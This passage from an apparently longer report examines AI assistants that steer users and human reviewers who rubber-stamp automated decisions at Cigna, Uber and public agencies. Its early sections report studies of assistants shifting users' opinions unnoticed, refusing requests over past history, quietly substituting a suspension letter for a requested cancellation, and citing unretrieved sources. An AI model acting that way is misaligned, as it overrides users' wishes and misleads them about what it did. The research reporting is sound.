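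That study covered one topic and used an old model. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about contested public issues while an assistant offered biased completions, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Warning some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

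New arguments from the assistant don't explain the whole shift in attitudes. The researchers showed some participants similar suggestions as ordinary text to read, and their attitudes shifted less than those of participants who wrote with the assistant. Perhaps people who accept a suggestion come to regard it as their own words and adjust their opinion to fit what they have written.

Because the warnings failed, designers of writing assistants may need to do more than disclose bias. Disclosure may be enough for a walker on a sponsored route, but a writer who learns that her assistant was biased has no record of the opinion she would have reached without it. She may be better off writing down her own view before she turns on the assistant.

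### A letter the user didn't ask for

An assistant can also change what a user does without changing her opinion. *When History Overrides Intent* (Wei Yang, 2026) studies assistants that use their memory of earlier conversations to second-guess a new request. Yang uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases where the assistant's picture of who the user has been overrides what she is asking for now, without her permission.

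Yang first collected 118 public reports from users. In one, a user asked for an image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called this procrastination and refused to help. In another, an engineering student said that an assistant refused to help choose electrical components while the student was signed in, but gave detailed help with the same request in a signed-out session. Selected complaints like these don't show how often this happens, and the signed-in account may not have caused the refusal. Yang then gave six models controlled conversation histories. The models generally kept positions from the earlier exchanges, but some openly resisted the new request while others altered their output.

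In Yang's final experiment, which had 360 participants, fewer people completed the task when the assistant openly resisted, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction. When the assistant quietly wrote a suspension letter for users who had asked to cancel, people completed the task about as often as usual, and 75 per cent sent the assistant's version. Eleven of them still said that they wanted to cancel.

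Those eleven are the clearest cases, because they sent a letter that contradicted their own stated wish. The others are harder to interpret. Some may have read the letter and decided that suspension was better, and some may have gone along with it because it was already written. Either way, a company that counted only completed tasks would see nothing wrong. Yang therefore proposes a separate measure, *faithful enactment*, for whether the finished action does what the user asked.

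An open refusal is more annoying than a substituted letter, but the user knows that the assistant has disagreed with her, and she can argue, write the letter herself or use another program. If the assistant substitutes a different letter, she has to notice the change before she can object to it. Nothing goes out until she presses "Send", but she may not know what she is approving.

Even a person who builds his own assistant can lose track of who decided what. In *The Interface Is Downstream*, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) describes Alicia, a personal agent he has built and used since January 2026. One week it produced a note suggesting that he was neglecting the work he really cared about, and he put aside a writing project as a result. He says he can't tell whether Alicia sharpened his judgment or replaced part of it. Its citations didn't help in tracing where ideas came from. A reviewer found that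 20 of the 33 citations examined pointed to sources the agent hadn't retrieved for the answer. Alicia had taken the claims, at least in part, from its own earlier summaries and cited the sources named in them. This is one man's account of one system, but unlike most users, he had access to all its files.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can show that an assistant is able to steer people, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. What they call *situational disempowerment potential* takes three forms. A conversation may distort users' picture of reality, for instance by confirming a belief that other people are persecuting them. It may lead them to value judgments that aren't authentically their own, as when the assistant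 tells them who is in the wrong in a relationship. Or it may lead them to act against their values, perhaps by sending a personal message that the assistant wrote entirely.

Severe cases were rare. Severe distortion of reality, the most common kind, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted action in about one in 6,000. But in a service that handled a million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 770 daily cases. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

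Users rated conversations with greater disempowerment potential more highly than others. This fits the placebo experiments, in which people's satisfaction was a poor guide to how much control they had. A company that trains its models on user approval could therefore end up rewarding conversations that put users' judgment at risk. But where users seemed to have acted on the assistant's judgments or scripts, their ratings fell below average, and some expressed regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

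The word "potential" matters because the researchers could see only what people typed. They couldn't find out whether a user sent the message or what became of the relationship. They also used a language model to classify the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Some users had asked for this kind of direction, and a person who chooses to hand over a decision has exercised some control.

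### The objection that all advice influences

A sceptic could say that none of this is new. Friends, newspapers and editors all change what people think, and people don't usually call that a loss of control. Someone who changes her mind about the death penalty after hearing a good argument has arguably used her judgment well. The experiments with opinionated assistants show that attitudes changed, but that alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

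The objection is right about influence in general, and a study that measures only a change of opinion doesn't refute it. But some of the findings go beyond ordinary advice. A friend who argues for a suspension doesn't usually secretly replace the letter you meant to send. Readers of a newspaper column know they are reading an opinion, whereas most participants in the larger writing experiments didn't realise that the suggestions they received were slanted. A user can weigh advice more fairly if she knows it is advice and roughly whose interests it serves. A company that sets the slant for millions of users also has more reach than any friend. However, the experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, so they don't show how biased commercial products are.

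These studies don't show how long the effects last. The feed users had one minute, the writers had 15, and the surveys on public issues came soon after the writing. The shift might fade within a week, or it might build up in someone who drafts every email with the same assistant for a year. People might also learn to spot the slant, as some of the writers eventually noticed that the sliders had no effect. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users for months, with a comparison group that writes without help, and ask for their opinions again long after they had closed the program.

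## Claim and welfare reviewers who rarely change the system's decision

The imaginary insurance clerk with her "Approve" button only slightly exaggerates some real jobs. A professional reviewer signs decisions about strangers, sometimes thousands in a month, and those strangers can hardly find out whether she read anything. The people who sent a suspension letter they hadn't asked for, by contrast, were handling their own affairs and could have read the letter first.

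### How Cigna's doctors refused claims

In many American states, a health insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, did this for a group of cheap tests and treatments. Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". By the reporters' account, it works as follows:

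1. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure.
2. After the treatment, the patient's doctor sends a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and software compares the codes with the list.
3. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim joins a batch for a *medical director*, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, and he signs the refusals electronically.
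5. The patient receives a letter over the medical director's name, explaining that the procedure wasn't medically necessary.

One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims. Internal records showed a slower average of 1.2 seconds a claim, across more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022. At that pace, all the refusals together took the doctors about 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 people working full time over the same two months.

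The doctors could have reviewed only a very small share of the claims carefully and still had this average. If they had spent ten minutes on one claim in every thousand, those claims would have taken half of the 100 hours.

More time wouldn't have helped much anyway, because the doctors saw so little information about each claim. Former employees said that medical directors didn't open patients' files, and two former doctors said that the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared, and a doctor who stopped to request a file would have cleared fewer. The medical director is formally a check on the system, since a refusal needs a signature, but he had almost nothing on which to base a different decision.

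### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) replied in July that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because it runs after the treatment. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't receive a bill if PxDx refuses the claim. According to a fuller version of the reply, Cigna automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and doctors can resubmit refused claims with a corrected code. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims and that the savings go to its clients, mostly employers.

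These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 refusals were 6 per cent of the claims that went through PxDx, the software checked about five million claims in two months. But the 94 per cent of claims paid isn't evidence of careful review, because no doctor looks at a claim that the software pays. A better measure would be how often a medical director pays a claim that the software marked for refusal, but neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report gives it.

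The two accounts conflict over what happens to the other 6 per cent. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from Becker's Payer Issues, summarises Cigna's position that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The limit of 50 doesn't show that they were reviewed individually, since a doctor working at the average pace would finish a batch in one minute.

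Muney also had the better argument for the process. Conventionally, a nurse and then a doctor read the file before Cigna refused a claim. That could cost a few hundred dollars, more than many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had been paying those claims without reviewing them. If the list of diagnoses is right, a doctor who reads the file will usually reach the same decision as the software, and everyone who pays premiums pays for the review.

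Nick van Terheyden's case shows what such a list can miss. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he could hardly have had one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Van Terheyden, a physician, had appealed twice, whereas Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

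The appeals that did come in often succeeded. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna about the high success rate, which she took as a sign that patients were paying for care the insurer should have covered. She may be right, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so their success rate may not hold for patients who didn't appeal.

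The people with the most control over these claims were probably the ones who wrote the list. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without opening the file. Officials estimated that the change would let them refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test. That decision settled more claims than a medical director could have read in a year, and Cigna didn't mention it in its letters to patients.

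### Where the lawsuit stands

Six patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the software. According to Courthouse News, Drozd rejected the idea that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he was ruling on what the plans require, and Cigna can still dispute what its doctors did. He also dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly refused benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit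 Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that the patients could amend and refile them.

Someone who suspects that nobody read her claim depends on the insurer to confirm it. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a distinctive letter and that their records contained none. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict its records. A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, said he had received a letter mentioning PxDx but didn't understand what it meant until he read ProPublica's article.

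In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In ordinary computing terms, a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm, though a very simple one. The doctor's authority doesn't depend on what the system is called, just as calling MCAS artificial intelligence would not have helped the MAX pilots.

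By August 2026, two of the six patients, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, remained in the case. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers were sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October, in what appears to be the same case, patients asked a federal court in California to let them represent a class of three million people. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides would argue over that request until March 2027, and the court had earlier set the trial for the following November. So the central factual question, whether Cigna's doctors exercised any judgment, was still open in late 2026.

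### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Reviewers in public services are easier to study because governments sometimes publish how often the reviewers disagree with the software. In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help a job centre could offer. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers in a computer, which calculated the profile. The clerk had the right to change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019.

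The formal override rate may understate how often clerks changed the system's result. A clerk who thought a profile was unfair could have changed how they recorded an answer until the computer produced a better profile, and this wouldn't count as an override. But the clerk would still have been working around the system without having authority over it, much like the operators at Bainbridge's plant who switched to manual control when no manager was around.

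Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire from the woman's statement and the police's own enquiries. The software then assigns one of five risk levels, and the police must provide the protection required at that level. An officer who disagrees can raise the level but not lower it. According to an external audit published by the Eticas Foundation in 2022, officers kept the software's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

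Allowing officers only to raise the risk rating is a sensible precaution, since they can't use an override to reduce someone's protection. But every increase commits the force to more visits or patrols, which may discourage a busy station from making one. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024) discusses a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at negligible or low risk. An officer's override might have mattered a great deal in those 55 cases. The figure doesn't show how often low ratings are wrong, though, because the review covered only women who were killed, and far more women with low ratings were not.

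The Polish and Spanish rates don't include a count of wrong scores, so they don't show whether the reviewers were passive or the software was usually right. Adding deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them would help settle this, but governments can hardly do that in domestic violence cases.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced almost exactly that experiment. Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline listen to reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to *screen in*, meaning that a social worker will investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that reduces hundreds of facts from public records to a score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates the chance that a child will later go into care and the chance of another report, and shows the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for going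 into care reaches 18, the tool displays a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite this label, the call worker can still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some of the inputs had been wrong. For example, the software had sometimes returned zeros for things that had happened. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were too high or too low, and the call workers hadn't been told. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores on the workers' screens with the scores the tool should have produced. The study covered 11,802 reports, from before and after the tool's introduction, in which the workers had a free choice.

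The workers chose different reports to screen in after the tool arrived, so they hadn't simply ignored it. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also often overrode the label by screening reports out, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They overrode it for 34 per cent of all reports that carried it, and for 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

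The results are clearest for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families agreed with them, opening a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. The screening workers did less well with scores that were too high, which they discounted noticeably only at the top of the scale.

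| System | What the reviewer had besides the score | What an override cost | Override rate | Did overrides fall on wrong scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, job centres | An interview with the person | Time, and perhaps trouble with a supervisor | 0.58% | Not known |
| Spain, VioGén | The woman's statement and police enquiries | More protection to provide; no lowering allowed | About 5% | Not known |
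| Allegheny, child welfare | The call and the county's records | A supervisor's approval | 34% of labelled reports | Yes: 43% of wrongly labelled reports |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first two cover all decisions and the third covers only reports with the mandatory label. But the difficulty of overriding the system can't explain the whole difference, since Allegheny's override process was the most formal of the three.

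De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The workers could still hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. The second advantage may not last. A worker who starts today learns the job with a score already on the screen, so she may never develop the skill that Bainbridge warned could fade.

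The workers may not have recognised that any score was wrong, and the fault went unreported for some time. They may just have heard something alarming in a call and acted on it, whatever the score was. That would still be effective review, and it fits the earlier criterion that a reviewer should be able to reach a judgment without the system. The wrong scores in this study were ones the tool miscalculated, so the study can't establish how well people correct a tool that works as its designers intended but predicts badly.

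### When the system is biased

A faulty score in Allegheny could visibly conflict with the record beside it, but bias is seldom visible in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60 of every 100 men who apply for a job and only 50 of every 100 equally qualified women. For every 100 women, it rejects 50, about ten of whom it would have recommended if they were men. A manager who reviews one rejected woman's application cannot tell whether that woman is one of the ten.

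In 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Participants whose system discriminated were just as likely to follow its recommendations as those whose system was designed to be fair. Many also put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The participants worked in human resources and banking, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the result, although their decisions didn't affect any real jobs or loans.

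Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Allegheny is again a partial exception. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had followed the tool alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers plainly changed the pattern the tool would have produced, though the smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since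 the right rates are unknown. Unlike the people in the laboratory, they knew the local families and had much more information than a short profile.

### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks lawmakers rely on the wrong safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued from empirical evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely notice bias. He also argued that requiring ineffective oversight makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system on the promise that somebody will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

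Green would reverse the order by requiring an agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. Cigna's process would presumably have failed under that rule if a public agency had proposed it, since nobody could have shown that a doctor catches errors in 1.2 seconds.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that reviewers fail for reasons organisations can change. They accept much of Green's diagnosis, including that people can miss errors or introduce new ones, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. But they treat oversight as something to be built, with trained staff, enough time, suitable displays and clear responsibilities, and judge it by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They also divide the work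 into layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, while others study combined results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Someone in the second layer could find the ten missing women, because the gap between 60 and 50 is visible only in the totals.

Allegheny is good evidence for this reply, because people there did catch errors when they had the original records, relevant training and a real right to disagree. But it doesn't show that most organisations will provide those conditions, and they have a financial reason not to. Cigna's process removed the expense of opening the file. Paying a hotline worker to spend several minutes on each report is justified because a mistake can endanger a child, whereas a few minutes of a doctor's time may cost more than a vitamin D test.

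Like Gaube and colleagues, Green wants oversight that works, and both sides accept that it is sometimes impossible. They differ mainly over what an agency should do before it knows whether its oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has evidence. The framework from Gaube and colleagues helps an agency design and document its oversight, but they list how to evaluate the result among the problems still to be solved. For decisions that are hard to undo, requiring evidence first seems safer. The delay does more harm where the existing human decisions are poor, because people are left with those decisions for longer.

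### Who takes the blame

When something goes wrong, a reviewer can take the blame, like the employee in the Uber test car. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. She argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a surprised crew. The public focused on the pilots' errors, and much less on a design that had left them with little practice at taking over.

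Elish's idea can excuse too much. An operator may have been careless, and some reviewers have more power than they use. Cigna's medical directors were well-qualified professionals who signed refusals, and they could at least have objected. But patients saw the directors' names in the letters and reporters later published them, while the officials who had added procedures to the list mostly stayed anonymous.

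People in this position may not accept the blame. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, the screen listed six actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it rated unsafe, leaving only four, two or one to choose from. The researchers made the tenth flight crash whatever participants did, then asked them how responsible they felt.

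Participants with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than all the others. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. They rated the developer's responsibility about the same as everyone else did, so they hadn't shifted the blame to the people who built the system, and some of the responsibility was assigned to no one.

The same participants had made the best decisions on the earlier flights because the only action left to them was the correct one. Cutting the number of available actions from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. The only restriction that made the drone safer therefore left the person nothing to decide, which raises the question of why a person was needed. The flights were simulated and the participants weren't trained overseers, so people with a licence or a career at stake might feel differently.

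Participants felt about as responsible when they had two available actions as when they had six. Faas and colleagues see this as a chance for designers to remove dangerous options without making overseers feel like bystanders. They also see potential for abuse. A company could put one obviously unsuitable option beside the recommended one, and its reviewers might then accept responsibility for decisions the software had already made.

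## Uber's driver deactivations and the legal test of human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people more protection against a decision that software makes alone than against one that a person helps to make. Companies therefore have a reason to show that a person took part, and courts have to determine whether that person had any effect on the outcome. Four Uber drivers relied on Article 22 in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

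### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber told each driver that the decision was final. Three of the four messages didn't explain what the driver was accused of doing. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber later said software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to examine other facts before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber closed an account only if both employees agreed.

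Requiring both employees to agree is, in theory, a good safeguard. Each employee was a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, and either could prevent a driver's deactivation by refusing to agree.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had nevertheless dismissed three of the drivers by automated means alone. Uber hadn't explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team spoke to a driver after a first warning before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

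The other driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court accepted that a person had probably played a real part in the decision.

The court found only that Uber hadn't shown what the staff in Kraków did, not that they had done nothing. This weaker finding was fair because Uber, not the drivers, held the records. A count of how often the team cleared drivers the software had flagged would have helped Uber. Any number above zero would have shown that a flag didn't always end in dismissal, though not that the team cleared the right drivers.

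### What "solely" means

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but they must then give the person safeguards, normally including the chance to put their case, challenge the decision and have a human step in. The drivers had lost a contract and a source of income, so the effects were clearly serious enough, and the case depended on whether the decisions were based "solely" on automated processing.

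Read literally, the word would let a company escape the rule by paying someone to click a button. Europe's data-protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines last revised in 2018. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, the regulators require that the human's part be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect the person to consider all the relevant data. This overlaps with Wagner's signs of a rubber stamp, though neither Wagner nor the regulators set thresholds.

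A demanding standard for human involvement is of little use if nobody tests a company's account of the facts. A lower court had ruled against the same four drivers in March 2021. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the drivers hadn't contested Uber's description of its risk team. Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, so the court accepted that people had made the decisions.

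In another case that year, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. This time Uber hadn't defended itself, and it later said it hadn't known about the proceedings. In both cases, the losing side didn't answer the winning side's account, so neither judgment is good evidence of what Uber's reviewers did.

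### The penalties that followed

The Court of Appeal ruled on the same day in two related cases about Uber and its competitor Ola. Metikoš writes that, across the three rulings, the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber had objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court replied that secrecy might justify withholding some details, but not refusing any explanation at all.

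Uber didn't comply in time. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay the dismissed drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a far larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated in the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and blocked or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both practices.

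The fine therefore concerns a simpler failing than the drivers' lawsuit did. In court, Uber could point to two employees who had approved each permanent dismissal for fraud. The regulator found that, in the cases it examined, nobody had looked at the case before the driver stopped earning.

Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The company calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It excludes drivers whom Uber blocked for a few days on suspicion of, for example, taking a detour to raise the fare, and who missed those days' work even if they were later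 cleared.

Uber also says that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed, and cites an analysis in which close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

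### When a score is already the decision

Uber both wrote the software and employed the reviewers. In many other cases, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in December 2023, involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The bank couldn't have explained the score because it had never seen the calculation.

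The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in protection, because Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency and the bank wouldn't have the information the applicant needed. Under this test, a bank clerk's signature on the refusal doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one, because the clerk may have relied heavily on the score.

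It is hard to establish how much the lender relied on the score. The German court that referred the case found that banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. Like a low override rate, that suggests heavy reliance but doesn't prove it. A careful lender might also refuse most of these people if the score is reasonably accurate.

The judgment also leaves open how far its reasoning applies inside a single company. Uber's risk team received a fraud signal from Uber's own software rather than from a second company, but the concern about a gap is similar. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

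### How newer laws describe the person

Legislators have since tried to define more exactly what the person must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems during use. Providers must design the systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Companies that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and dismissal, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other safety laws.

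California's privacy regulator adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, must comply by January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

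The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is much less specific. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation offers safeguards, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

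| | GDPR Article 22, with the guidelines | EU AI Act | California regulations | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Understands the system's limits and can interpret its output | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Not specified |
| Analysis | Considers all the relevant data | Monitors the system and watches for automation bias | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Not specified, but the extent of profiling counts |
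| Authority | Can change the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | Can change the decision on the basis of the analysis | Not specified |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but oversight must be possible during use | No minimum | No minimum |
| If the person meets the standard | Article 22 doesn't apply | The Act's other duties still apply | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |

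None of the four sets a minimum time for each case, though lack of time is the easiest sign of rubber-stamping to measure. A fixed minimum would be arbitrary, because a child-welfare report takes longer to review than a duplicate invoice. But a duty to analyse requires reviewers to spend some time on each case. A company whose reviewers worked as fast as Cigna's doctors would struggle to show that they had analysed the output and all the other relevant information.

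Baum and Laux argue that the two European laws differ in kind. Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a person was present in the decision process, so they argue that a perfunctory human check could satisfy it, whereas Article 14 depends on whether the person is effective. The wording supports them, but the guidelines and the Amsterdam judges already require more than presence. A better reason to distinguish the laws, shown in the last row of the table, is that a company can avoid Article 22 by involving a person properly, but a high-risk system remains high-risk however good its overseers are.

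The AI Act also has a gap, because it covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which is meant to exclude software that merely follows rules written by people. If people wrote ERAF's dozens of rules, Uber's fraud software might fall outside the Act. Article 22 would still apply, because it covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

### Whether adding a person removes protection

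In three of the four columns, the legal protection ends once a person is sufficiently involved. Critics consider this a loophole because a company can reduce what it owes the affected person by adding a reviewer at the end, even if the software still largely makes the decision.

Metikoš objects that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation of the software's logic to decisions that fall under Article 22. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore had no right to learn how the software had singled out the account, while the other three, whom Uber had treated worse, did. Yet the explanation would have been at least as useful to the interviewed driver, because it is hard to answer an accusation of fraud without knowing what prompted it.

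Defenders of the rule can reply that it gives companies a reason to provide real human review. If only real involvement counts, a company that wants to avoid Article 22 has to pay for trained reviewers, give them the evidence and let them disagree. A law that imposed the same duties whether or not anyone reviewed the case would remove that incentive. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as written, but it depends on somebody detecting false claims of review. The 2021 judgment shows how easily a court can accept a company's description when nobody challenges it. Overturning that judgment took the drivers two more years and an appeal backed by a union.

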